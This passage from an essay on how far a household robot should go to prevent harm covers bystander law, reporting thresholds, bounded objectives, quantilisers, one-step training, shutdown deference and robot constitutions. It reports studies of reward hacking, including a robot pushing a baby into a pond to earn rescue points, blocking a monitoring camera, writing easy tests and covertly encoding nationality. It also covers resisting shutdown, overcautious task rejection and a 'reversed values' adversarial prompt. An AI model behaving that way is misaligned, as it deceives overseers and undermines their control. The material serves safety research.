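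If the robot is the only one able to help, it has a strong reason to act. This could be true of the fire at two in the morning, and it is quite likely to be true of the bruises. But if ten robots on the street all see the smoke, and each is excused because another one *could* call, perhaps none of them will. The Vermont General Assembly's *Emergency medical care* statute avoids this by excusing bystanders only when help "is being provided by others". In Germany, according to MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon*, people also escape liability if somebody else is able to step in directly. Vermont's wording is better for robots, which could easily check that one of them has made the call.

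The owner's consent would settle many cases fairly. If Harriet agrees when she buys the robot that it will stop for people who collapse in the street, she can't fairly complain if her ice cream melts while it helps someone. But a parent who was hurting a child would tell the robot to ignore the bruises, and the child never agreed to that. The Partnership Principle sensibly limits consent here, at least if the robot helps to look after the child, since owners can't waive duties that they themselves owe to the child.

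None of these grounds works alone, but a designer could combine them. Within its role, the robot would prevent harm itself. Outside its role, it would respond only to emergencies it comes across, where it can do something useful and nobody else is already doing it. Usually it would just make a phone call. Harriet could widen these responsibilities, but couldn't reduce them below what she owes other people anyway.

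### What the law asks of bystanders

Under English common law, people generally have no duty to protect one another from harm. Leggatt and Burrows explain that someone is normally liable in negligence only for making another person worse off. Deka Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) reports the ruling in the black ice case that the police owed no duty to the victim of the later crash. Leggatt and Burrows call the officers' failure a "serious dereliction of their public duty", but that wasn't enough to make them liable to pay compensation.

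Three earlier cases involved fire brigades. In Hampshire, firefighters turned off a working sprinkler system and the building burned down. In London, a crew attended fires on waste ground and left without inspecting the premises next to it, where a fire later broke out. In West Yorkshire, firefighters couldn't find enough water to save a chapel. The court held only the Hampshire brigade liable, because only that brigade had made matters worse. Under the same rule, Harriet's robot would be at fault for turning off the neighbour's sprinklers but not for watching the house burn.

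39 Essex Chambers' *Tindall and Another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) summarises the exceptions that courts have developed. A person may have to protect others if she has special control over the source of the danger, has stopped someone else from stepping in, or has assumed responsibility for the victim. All three could easily arise in a home, for example when a robot is minding a lit hob or a baby. A person who created the danger may also have a duty to help. According to a case note published by the Hawaii State Legislature, someone who commits a crime must get the victim any necessary medical aid.

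Other legal systems require everyone to help in an emergency. The table compares three such duties. The German duty is in section 323c of the *German Criminal Code* (Gesetze im Internet). The French duty is in article 223-6 of the Penal Code, which the Justice Ministry explained in answer to Brugnera's parliamentary question, *Soins en urgence à des personnes accidentées sur la voie publique* (2018).

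| Place | When a person must help | Main limits | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | In an accident, common danger or emergency | Help must be necessary and reasonable to expect, given the danger to the helper and any other important duties | One year in prison or a fine |
| France | When somebody is in peril | No risk to the helper or to others | Five years in prison and a €75,000 fine |
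| Vermont | When they know somebody faces grave physical harm | No danger to the helper, no interference with important duties to others, nobody else already helping | A $100 fine |

The French duty is to act in person, call for help, or do both if necessary. The helper doesn't have to succeed. Vermont has also had to make an exception for some adults' own decisions. Under a section of its law reproduced in Justia's *2014 Vermont Statutes* (2014), nobody has to stop a terminally ill patient from taking a lethal dose of medication.

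German law also separates this small duty to everyone from the larger duties that come with a special position, such as being a parent. The law professor Bernd Heinrich (2025), in *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB*, notes that breaching the general duty doesn't by itself create one of the special ones. A robot could likewise have a modest duty to anyone in an emergency and a more demanding one to the people in its care.

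A duty of this kind could require Robbie to stop for the man with the heart attack without sending it to Somalia, which a loyalty weight alone couldn't always do. Robbie comes across the man in the street, but it would have to go looking for people to help in Somalia. The German phrase "common danger or emergency" could in principle cover a famine, though, so the limit depends mostly on what we can reasonably expect of the helper. People have a rough shared sense of that, but a designer would have to spell it out for a robot. Designers also needn't copy the common law's reluctance to require help, because requiring a robot to phone the fire brigade takes away far less freedom than threatening to punish a person for not phoning.

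### Telling a human instead

A robot that shouldn't intervene can still tell somebody. Hutler and colleagues describe this as handing off the decision to a human partner. Under some laws, a person may notify someone instead of helping. Article 98 of the Turkish Penal Code, quoted in Lewik's *Failure in the duty of assistance or notification*, punishes anyone who neither assists a person unable to care for themselves nor immediately notifies the authorities.

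Handing over takes too long when a child is already falling. It suits the fire and the bruises better, because a human can check what is happening before anyone does something drastic. But false alarms have a cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, b the benefit of reporting a real danger, and f the cost of a false alarm. The robot should report if p·b > (1 − p)·f, which is the same as

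p > f/(b + f).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 1,000 for both the fire and the bruises. If a wasted trip by the fire brigade counts as a harm of 5, the robot should call whenever the chance of a fire is above about 0.5%. A false accusation of child abuse does much more damage. If it counts as a harm of 200, the robot needs to be about 17% sure of abuse.

Even with a good detector, a robot might not be very sure that a child is being abused. Imagine robots in 1,000 homes, and that someone is abusing a child in 10 of them. If the robots detect 9 of the 10 cases and wrongly flag 5% of the other 990 homes, they raise about 50 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so only about 15% of alarms are right. The robot should therefore try something less drastic before phoning the police, such as asking the child what happened.

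The robot also has to tell the right person. Waking Harriet is sensible if there is smoke next door, but asking her about the bruises could warn the abuser. A report doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, or be liable if they don't. Kennedys' *The duty of care owed by public authorities* describes a 2015 case in which the UK Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty of care to protect a woman from her ex-partner, who had threatened to kill her and then did. So a robot that has reported a fire should keep watching, and call again if nobody comes.

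To detect abuse reliably, the robot might have to watch everyone in the home and remember what it saw. That would be a serious loss of privacy for the 990 families in which nobody is abusing a child, and some people might respond by shutting the robot out of their rooms. Hutler and colleagues think society as a whole should decide trade-offs like this through democratic institutions.

Doctors may break confidentiality only in limited cases. In guidance on terrorism, France's medical council, the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins, cites two main provisions. One punishes anyone who could safely prevent a serious crime or a physical attack by acting immediately and chooses not to. The other lets doctors inform the authorities about dangerous patients who have a weapon or say they intend to get one. A household robot could have a similarly short list of exceptions to confidentiality. It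 could also report only what it comes across while working, without searching rooms or reading messages. It would miss some abuse as a result, but few people would want to live with a robot that searched for it.

### The robot that pushes a baby into a pond

A designer who wants a robot to prevent harm might reward it for each rescue. In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022) show how this could go wrong. They imagine a robot nanny that scores 0.5 when a baby has been rescued, −0.2 when the baby is in the water, and 0 for leaving a dry baby alone. If the robot adds up its scores, it earns 0.3 each time it pushes the baby into a pond and pulls him out again, or 3 for doing this ten times.

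Yun and colleagues tried three other ways of scoring a sequence of events. In their example, the baby is already in the water when the robot arrives. The robot rescues him, then either stops, or pushes him back in and rescues him again.

| Scoring rule | Rescues him once | Rescues him, pushes him in, rescues him again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the scores of all the states | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Add up the bad states after the first state, then divide by the total number of bad states | 0 | −0.1 |
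| The same, but count a bad state less each time it recurs | 0 | −0.05 |

Under the averaging rule, the robot has no reason to prefer rescuing the baby once to rescuing him twice. The other two rules discourage it from pushing him back in, and under them it isn't responsible for the danger he was in when it arrived.

However, all three rules depend only on which states occur, not on who caused them. If the baby's brother pushes him in the second time, the sequence of states is the same, so a robot that rescued the baby twice and never pushed him gets the same −0.1 as the robot that did push him. Yun and colleagues conclude that a good scoring rule would need notions such as causation, blame and intention.

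One way to account for causation is to use the world without the robot as the baseline. Suppose staying dry is worth 0, getting wet −0.2 and drowning −1, and the baby would drown if nobody pulled him out.

| What happens | Outcome | Outcome without the robot | Robot's credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot pushes the baby in and rescues him | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| His brother pushes him in and the robot rescues him | −0.2 | −1 | +0.8 |
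| The robot shuts the garden gate before he reaches the pond | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The robot now gets a lower reward if it creates an emergency, and it gets more for shutting the gate than for a dramatic rescue. If it were rewarded for each rescue, it would get nothing for shutting the gate. But the outcome without the robot can only be estimated, so a robot that overestimates the danger could get credit for shutting gates all day. The comparison also fails, as it did for the two SS officers, if one robot pushes the baby into the water and a second would have done so anyway.

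Counting only the consequences within a time limit wouldn't help either. *Machine Ethics* points out that if only immediate effects mattered, a killer robot could arrange for its victim to die a week later. A limit of a month or a year has the same problem.

A designer could avoid some of this by treating rescue as a duty, so that the robot loses points for failing to help but earns none for helping. French law works roughly this way, since it punishes people who stand by but doesn't pay people who help. The robot would then gain nothing by pushing the baby in. But unless looking after the baby was part of its job, it might avoid ponds altogether so that it never had to rescue anyone.

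### What about the harm outside the boundary?

Wherever the designer draws the boundary, some people outside it will suffer harm that the robot could have prevented. A robot that responds only to emergencies it comes across won't help a stranger in Somalia, and if every robot follows the same rule, no robot will help that stranger. A utilitarian could fairly say that the designer has merely chosen whom to neglect.

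Removing the boundary wouldn't prevent all of that harm, because robots also intervene when they shouldn't, as they did in HomeLoop. A robot responsible for more people has more chances to intervene wrongly, often in places it knows less about. This is a good reason for caution now, but it gets weaker as robots improve.

A better reply is that limiting one robot's responsibilities needn't limit the help available overall. A town doesn't need every driver to put out fires, because it has a fire brigade. Dedicated relief robots could similarly respond to famines. If people find a harm that nobody is responsible for, they can assign someone to deal with it and be accountable for that decision.

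This reply depends on somebody filling the gaps. Where nobody does, people will die whom a robot without the boundary might have saved, and a designer who draws the boundary has to accept that. The boundary is easier to justify when helping would take the robot away from Harriet permanently than when it would take only a phone call. Harriet gains almost nothing, for example, if a robot assigned to wash up ignores smoke next door. The designer should therefore make the robot responsible for reporting far more harms than it must prevent itself.

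## How can a goal be written so that it stays limited?

Once a designer has decided which harms the robot is responsible for, someone still has to specify the rest of its job. An instruction such as "Clean the kitchen by six" leaves most of it unspecified.

### A specification for one kitchen

A specification can limit at least seven things. For each one, the table gives the limit for Harriet's kitchen and shows what a robot that pursues its goal vigorously might do if the designer left that limit out.

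| Limit | Harriet's specification | With this line left blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Wash the dishes and put them away, wipe the worktops, mop the floor | Repaints the walls |
| Place | The kitchen, and the hall cupboard where the mop lives | Scrubs the street outside so that nobody treads dirt in |
| Time | Start at four and stop at six, finished or not | Guards the floor all night |
| People counted | Anyone in the kitchen while the robot is working | Leaves for a family with a filthier kitchen |
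| Means | The tools and products in the cupboard, and honest requests to people in the room; no blocking doors, buying things or bringing in help | Hires ten cleaners on Harriet's credit card |
| Effort | One pass over each surface, one check, and a second pass where the check fails | Goes on checking until six |
| Level of success | No food, grease or puddles that a person standing up would notice | Sterilises the worktops |

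The robot also needs an emergency rule, which overrides the lines above and can be narrow:

1. If the robot notices that someone in the kitchen is about to be seriously hurt, it puts down what it is holding and calls out.
2. If a warning would come too late, it catches or shields the person, provided it can reach them without leaving the kitchen and is unlikely to hurt anybody. If two people are in danger, it goes to the nearer one and doesn't switch.
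3. If it happens to notice a fire, a gas leak or a person who has collapsed, inside or outside the kitchen, it tells Harriet. If she doesn't answer at once, it phones the emergency services.
4. It earns no points for any of this, and it waits for Harriet before it starts cleaning again.

Specifying the dishes is the easy part. Naiff and Goel discuss a puzzle from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate "and do nothing else". Most of the table spells out what those last words mean in a kitchen, but it is bound to be incomplete. For example, the ban on blocking doors doesn't stop the robot from leaving the floor so wet that nobody wants to come in.

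### From 0.999 to 0.9999

Suppose the robot scores 1 if the kitchen is clean at six and 0 if it isn't. A robot that maximises its expected score maximises p, the probability that the kitchen is clean at six. The task is small, but p can always increase. If each check catches nine in ten of the remaining mistakes, one more check raises p from 0.999 to 0.9999, and the next raises it to 0.99999. No number of checks raises it to 1, so a robot that values nothing else should keep checking.

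In a house with guests, spilled drinks are a greater danger to the floor than missed crumbs. If there is a 1% chance that somebody spills a drink before six, keeping everyone out raises p by about 0.01, which is eleven times the gain from the check that took p from 0.999 to 0.9999. The robot would also raise p by staying switched on in case it had to mop again.

A designer could penalise the robot for its effort. At 0.0001 points a minute, a five-minute check loses 0.0005 points, so the robot would make the check that gains 0.0009 and skip the next one, which gains only 0.00009. But bolting the door takes two seconds, so the penalty for it would be tiny. Because an effort penalty restrains repeated checking much better than quick, drastic action, the designer still has to limit the means the robot can use.

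### A score with a ceiling

A bounded objective is one the robot can fully meet with modest success, so the robot has no reason to wash the neighbours' dishes for extra points. It also limits how much the robot can gain from any plan. If the maximum score is 1 and the robot already expects 0.999, no plan can add more than 0.001. If the designer also deducts 1 point for shutting a guest out, the robot won't accept even a 0.2% chance of doing so.

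A ceiling on the robot's score makes the robot easy to deter, because a small penalty can outweigh the little it has left to gain, but the designer has to specify that penalty separately. If the designer forgot to include the effect on the guest, the robot will bolt the door even for a gain of 0.001.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) limits the robot by leaving it unsure how bad its rewards could get. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the robot's prior beliefs allow for a terrible reward of −L. After long experience of rewards near 1, the robot has little to gain from an unfamiliar action, which could, as far as it knows, lead to −L. When its predicted score (an average of future rewards that gives more weight to the near future) falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. If L is 100 and the robot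 otherwise expects about 1, this happens once it sees a 2% chance of being stuck at −100.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that a robot designed this way eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, although it learns from mentors less and less often. The chance that it starts a random period under a mentor is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. They also prove that, roughly, the robot won't be the first to cause any event with a short enough description, so it shouldn't bolt the door on a guest if no mentor ever has.

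The proofs assume that the true environment is among those the robot considers possible. They also rely on an ideal reasoner that no computer could run in full, so a real robot would have to approximate it. The mentors have to know a safe action, though they needn't recognise every dangerous one. The design suits a gas leak when Harriet is at home, because the robot recognises that the situation is unfamiliar and lets her take over. It suits the guest and the hot pan less well, because the guest may burn a hand while the robot waits for a mentor. The design also doesn't discourage a fifth check of the floor, because that isn't a novel situation.

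### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon's simpler idea, satisficing, is to take any option that is good enough. Harriet's robot could accept any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a clean kitchen. It would then have no reason to raise that chance from 99.9% to 99.99%.

The rule also gives the robot no reason not to bolt the door. Mopping once and mopping behind a bolted door both pass, so Harriet gets whichever plan the robot happens to consider first. If no plan reaches 95%, the rule gives the robot no guidance. The designer could have the robot consider ordinary plans first, but that requires some record of what an ordinary plan looks like.

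### Copying the better cleaners

Quantilisers use such a record. Jessica Taylor proposed them in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example is a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash in the process.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as a large record of how people clean kitchens. It ranks the actions by its own score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to how common it is. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action in the record.

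The guarantee holds because keeping only a fraction q of the distribution makes any remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was. If people bar the kitchen door on one evening in 10,000, a robot with q = 0.1 does so on at most one evening in 1,000, or about once every three years. A maximiser that scored this plan highest would do it every evening. The same factor limits damage that the score leaves out. If the cleaners in the record cause an average of k in such damage, the quantiliser's expected damage is at most k/q.

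The designer therefore has to choose q with some care. In this example the numbers are invented and k is 1.

| q | Average score of the plans kept | Most the hidden damage can average | Guaranteed result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 97 | 100 | −3 |

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's theorems and shows when they don't apply. The bound of k/q assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be a cost. Suppose half the cleaners air the room, which takes longer and has a hidden benefit of 100, while the other half use bleach with the windows shut, which is quicker and has a hidden cost of 100. The hidden effects average zero, so k and the bound are both zero. But a robot that ranks by speed with q = 0.5 copies only the cleaners who use bleach, and loses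 100 every time. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad scores. A car that should have reached a finishing line earned points for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could run up its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximisers all exploited the score and did badly at the real task, and the quantilisers beat them on all three. Quantilisers were clearly better than plain imitators only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and were somewhat worse at the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. These tests therefore support plain imitation more than they support quantilising.

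Long jobs cause another problem. If the robot picks from the best tenth separately at each of five steps, a particular sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as it was among people. The robot should rank whole evenings of cleaning instead, but that requires records of many evenings.

The hardest part is finding a distribution to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising with picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, but the paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. People are a reasonable source for mopping, but a poorer one for anything a robot can do and a person can't, such as working all night or holding a door shut with a motor. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also analyses quantilisers and finds that tendencies to seek power are not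 unique to maximisers. Choosing at random among good plans doesn't help much if most of them have the robot keep its off switch out of reach.

### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does not maximise anything. The agent tracks several measurements and has a set of acceptable totals for them, called its aspiration. One example in the paper is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than a euro each. A designer can also limit probabilities, for example by requiring at least a 95% chance of a clean kitchen and at most a 0.1% chance that anybody finds the door blocked.

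At each step the agent works out which totals it could still reach, picks an action fairly freely, and balances it with other actions so that the expected total stays within the aspiration. Suppose that mopping once leaves 80% of the floor clean, mopping twice leaves 98%, and Harriet wants an average between 90% and 95%. If the robot picks mopping once, it can do so on at most 44% of evenings and must mop twice on the rest.

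Dima and colleagues prove that their agent always meets its aspiration on average if some course of action can. The agent needs a complete model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. Adding a clock to the description of the world satisfies the last condition. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible changes from one situation to another, which is efficient for planning but still impractical for a kitchen with a billion arrangements of objects. They suggest that learning could replace the exact calculation, and report promising early results for a single measurement.

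A robot can meet a target on average and still produce unreliable results. It could satisfy the fruit order by bringing home twenty pieces half the time and nothing the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest that, among the actions that meet the target, the agent should prefer those with less variable results or those close to what people normally do. They warn against maximising either preference, because that would bring back the original problem.

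An upper limit can also backfire. If one ordinary pass gives a 99.9% chance of a clean kitchen and the designer sets a range of 95% to 99%, the robot must sometimes leave the kitchen dirty to stay in range. For cleaning, it seems better to set only the lower limit and let the robot choose freely among options above it. This makes the agent a satisficer at first, although its later targets may fall short of the maximum and give it less reason to pursue the best result.

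### Approval one step at a time

Instead of changing how the robot chooses, as all of these designs do, a designer can change how it learns. Suppose the robot gets its reward at six, when a camera inspects the floor. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to later reward, could teach the robot to nudge the bin in front of the camera at half past four.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent only on the reward for its current step. An overseer adds an estimate of how much the step will help later, so that the agent still does useful long-term work. The robot gets credit for filling the bucket because Harriet can see why that helps. It gets none for moving the bin unless she thinks that is a good idea too, and a successful trick at six o'clock doesn't increase the reward for what the robot did at half past four. Farquhar and colleagues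 prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control its later situations or rewards, whereas an ordinary one does.

The one-step method was tested in three settings. In one, a simulated robot had to push a single box into a hole while a camera monitored it. With a long enough planning horizon, the robot learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but it did not learn this with the one-step method. In another setting, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With the one-step method, it got a lower training reward but wrote programs that did better on proper tests.

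In the third, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, so that identical finances looked worse for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. One-step training didn't teach it to do this unless the approval for each summary depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model went on to make. The overseer therefore has to judge a step by whether it looks sensible rather than by its result.

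The method doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. A robot that sweeps the crumbs under the rug while Harriet looks at her phone gets her approval straight away. It can also gain by persuading her that a bad step is a good one. The robot will also miss excellent plans that no overseer would have recognised, which is why Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025.

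*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a similar objection to optimising less hard in general, predicting that it would lose too much performance to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to short-horizon training, which leaves short tasks unaffected. Lost performance matters less in a kitchen. A company racing to build the best coding agent may not accept a 5% loss, but Harriet would hardly notice if her robot cleaned the floor 5% less well.

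### Rules that standing still can't break

Several lines of the specification are constraints, which rule out certain acts by the robot. One is "Do not block the door", which differs from the goal "keep the number of people shut out as low as possible". If Harriet's cousin is about to lock two children out in the garden, a robot with the goal should lock the cousin in the pantry, because that keeps the number at one instead of two. The constraint forbids this, but still allows the robot to call Harriet.

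If standing still never breaks any of the constraints, the robot can always obey all of them at once. Let C₁, C₂, …, Cₘ be the sets of actions that each constraint allows, and let ∅ again be standing still. If ∅ belongs to every set, the sets share at least one action, however many constraints the designer adds, so nobody has to rank them. The worst result is a robot that does nothing, which is annoying but easy to notice.

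If guest A is reaching for the hot pan and guest B is slipping on the wet floor, Asimov's inaction clause adds two more sets, the actions that save A and the actions that save B, and neither includes standing still. If the robot can't reach both guests in time, no action is in both sets, so whatever it does breaks a rule. The designer then has to rank the rules or weigh the harms. With no limit on the clause's scope, there will always be two people somewhere whom the robot can't both save.

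The emergency rule for Harriet's kitchen avoids this by requiring particular acts rather than results. The robot has to call out, go to the nearer person if it can, and not switch. It can do all that even when it fails to save B. The safe fallback changes from "stand still" to "stop and call out", which every other constraint in the specification allows.

A fallback also has to stay safe throughout the task, and stopping isn't a safe fallback while oil is heating on the hob. So the specification must bar the robot from starting anything it couldn't safely abandon, or at least hand over to someone in the room. This would rule out some useful work, including most frying.

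### Ranking deference above the task

Suppose Harriet tells the robot to stop at five. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows why adding a fixed bonus for being off to the robot's task score fails. If being off is worth more than cleaning, the robot has an incentive to be off whether or not anybody asked, and if it is worth less, the robot has an incentive to evade the order. The points have to depend on what Harriet said, so that the robot gains by being off when she says "stop" and by staying on when she doesn't.

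The bonus for obeying must also outweigh any reward the robot could get from the task. For an open-ended harm minimiser, no finite bonus is large enough. If obeying is worth a million points and each life saved is worth 1,000, the robot disobeys once it expects to save 1,001 people by doing so. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task.

Ranking goals can recreate the problem from the start of this section in the top-ranked goal. If that goal is to maximise the *probability* of obeying a shutdown order, the robot can always raise it further, say from 0.999 to 0.9999, for example by sitting next to Harriet all afternoon so that it doesn't miss an order. It never gets to the dishes, because they count only when its options tie on the top-ranked goal. The top-ranked goal therefore has to be one the robot can satisfy completely.

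Nayebi's ranked objective mostly meets this condition. The robot adds up five scores, each multiplied by a weight:

- **Deference:** +1 if it proposes an action and waits for approval, −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
- **Off switch:** 0 if its move leaves the chance that the switch works unchanged, and less if it doesn't.
- **Truth:** +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
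- **Impact:** 0 for no impact, down to −1.
- **Task:** anything between −B and B.

The deference score depends only on the robot's own move, so a robot that waits gets the maximum score and cannot raise it by doing anything more. The second score penalises changes in either direction, so the robot has no reason to guard its switch.

Because the task score has a limit, finite weights are enough. If B = 1 and the smallest impact that counts is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The robot loses 2 × 34 = 68 points if it acts without approval. Even if doing so took it from lying to telling the truth (44 points), from the greatest impact to none (21) and from the worst task result to the best (2), it would gain only 67 points, so it waits for approval.

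Nayebi proves that with such weights, in a single round, a robot following the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero. It does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds however bad the human's judgement is, whereas the robot in the off-switch game asks Harriet only if she is right more often than it is.

That makes the robot controllable, but Nayebi proves that being controllable doesn't imply being useful, or the reverse. To show that people are at least no worse off on average, he also assumes that the human switches the robot off whenever its proposal looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average. The second assumption would fail for a robot that brings somebody's insulin.

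Real robots would have to learn the five scores and would make mistakes. Nayebi bounds the chance of a violation by a constant times the total error in planning and scoring. With the weights above, the constant is about 11. On a scale where the best possible total is 57, an error of 0.001 allows violations up to 1.1% of the time, and an error of 0.1 makes the bound useless because it exceeds 100%. The designer can widen the gaps between the weights, but a mistake in a learned score is also multiplied by that score's weight.

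The extension to many rounds is much weaker than it looks. In the 2025 version, every safety margin has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the robot values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, and M is the sum of the five weights after multiplying the task weight by B (101 with the weights above). One of the margins is always smaller than the impact weight, and M is always more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1. The proof therefore covers only robots that value a reward one step later less than a tenth as much as the same reward now. The promise that people end up no worse off requires the task score on safe steps to be at least B, which is the maximum, and then allows no error.

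Nayebi's February 2026 revision fixes a different weakness. The original impact score compared the world before and after the robot's move, so if a guest ate some cake in the meantime, that would have counted as the robot's impact. The revised score compares the world after the move with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing from that step on. The revision also penalises the robot for changing its own five scores or getting a person to change them.

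Harriet would still have to approve every wipe of the cloth. She could instead approve the whole specification at four o'clock, as most owners would want to, but the robot would then act without waiting for her approval at each step. The one-round proof doesn't cover that case. Nayebi also lists robot control, with its continuous range of movements, as a setting where the impact score still needs work.

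Other work seeks deference without a list of ranked scores. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that a designer can convert any goal of a certain basic kind into one that accepts updates. Under a further condition, the robot can behave much as it would have under the original goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement, that the robot not prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. This would let a designer exclude requests from toddlers. The paper also drops the usual rule that the robot must never cause a shutdown request. That seems sensible, since a robot that is about to flood the kitchen should be able to tell Harriet to turn it off.

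As of September 2026, *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem. Nayebi's one-round theorem holds under its assumptions, but a household robot works for years, and someone could tamper with it. He proves that no program can decide, for every robot that a hacker might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules. He also shows that a program can check a fixed number of steps in a reasonable time, which is another reason to give the robot a job that ends at a set time, such as six o'clock.

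## What limits do current robots and AI assistants have?

Google DeepMind has already run robots under written rules that leave out the inaction clause. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that used 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months. The robots handled objects to collect data for training later robots. They worked in offices, kitchens and cafeterias and usually came up with their own tasks, so the researchers had to limit what they could choose.

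### Asimov's Laws without the inaction clause

For each task, one model described the view from the robot's camera, and a language model listed things the robot could do there. The language model then rejected unsuitable tasks in a second pass, and the robot attempted one of the rest at random. At both stages, the language model's prompt included a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English. The list starts with a version of Asimov's Laws that Ahn and colleagues changed in two ways.

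Ahn and colleagues removed the inaction clause because the robots had only limited agency and the team did "not want to bias towards in-action". Asimov added the clause to make robots act, but the language model in this system could only use the rules to reject tasks, so the clause could not have led it to rescue anybody. An overcautious model might instead have rejected wiping a table because somebody could come to harm in the meantime. This is probably what the team had in mind, though they don't spell it out.

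They also moved self-protection above obedience, reasoning that the robots were "currently more in need of protection from humans" than humans were from the robots, since people might ask for tasks that endangered the robots. A robot told to drive down a flight of stairs therefore refuses, whereas under Asimov's order it would have to obey.

The other rules are much more specific:

- no tasks involving humans, animals or other living things
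- no sharp objects, such as knives
- no electrical objects, such as computers
- nothing heavier than a book
- nothing that needs two arms.

Under these rules, a robot couldn't unplug a smoking toaster, or catch a child, which is a living thing, falling off a chair. But the language model didn't have to apply the rules strictly. Its prompt includes a sample answer that allows watering a plant, with a human operator controlling the robot.

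Besides the written rules, Ahn and colleagues gave each robot a bounded area to stay in, a physical stop button, and a force limit that made it pause if its joints met too much resistance. They removed dangerous objects beforehand, and someone had to keep the robots in sight unless they had fenced off the area.

The researchers' tests show why these precautions were needed. In 64 ordinary scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, and the researchers judged 31 of them unsuitable. The second check rejected 17 of those 31, along with 28 suitable tasks. The other 14 unsuitable tasks were all meant for a human operator, who could still reject them and did so.

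The team then set up five harder scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without the constitution, only 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. With the constitution at both stages, 83% of the tasks that passed met that standard, but about one in six was still unsafe or infeasible.

### How do Asimov's Laws score against other rules?

Hand-written rules miss unusual dangers, so a later Google DeepMind team had a model write the rules instead. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) started with ordinary pictures from robots' cameras and used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a small child or a chainsaw. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for each scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The team merged these rules into constitutions of various lengths. In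 some versions, a model also looked for cases where a rule would go wrong and amended the rule to cover them.

The same work produced the ASIMOV Benchmark, which adds questions based on hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. A model has to determine whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements.

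A companion paper, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), used a language model to recall decisions made by robots and AIs in 824 works of fiction and suggest alternatives. Three people labelled the answers to 51 of the resulting questions, and the main scores use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. These questions came from six works, including Asimov's "Runaround". The ASIMOV Benchmark also includes questions from SciFi-Benchmark.

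Both papers also tested the rules with a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still follow any constitution it had. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, reversed values | SciFi, normal | SciFi, reversed values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
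| Three Laws, amended once by a model | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 85.6% | 58.1% | 93.7% | 64.6% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 91.0% | 76.7% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction, amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

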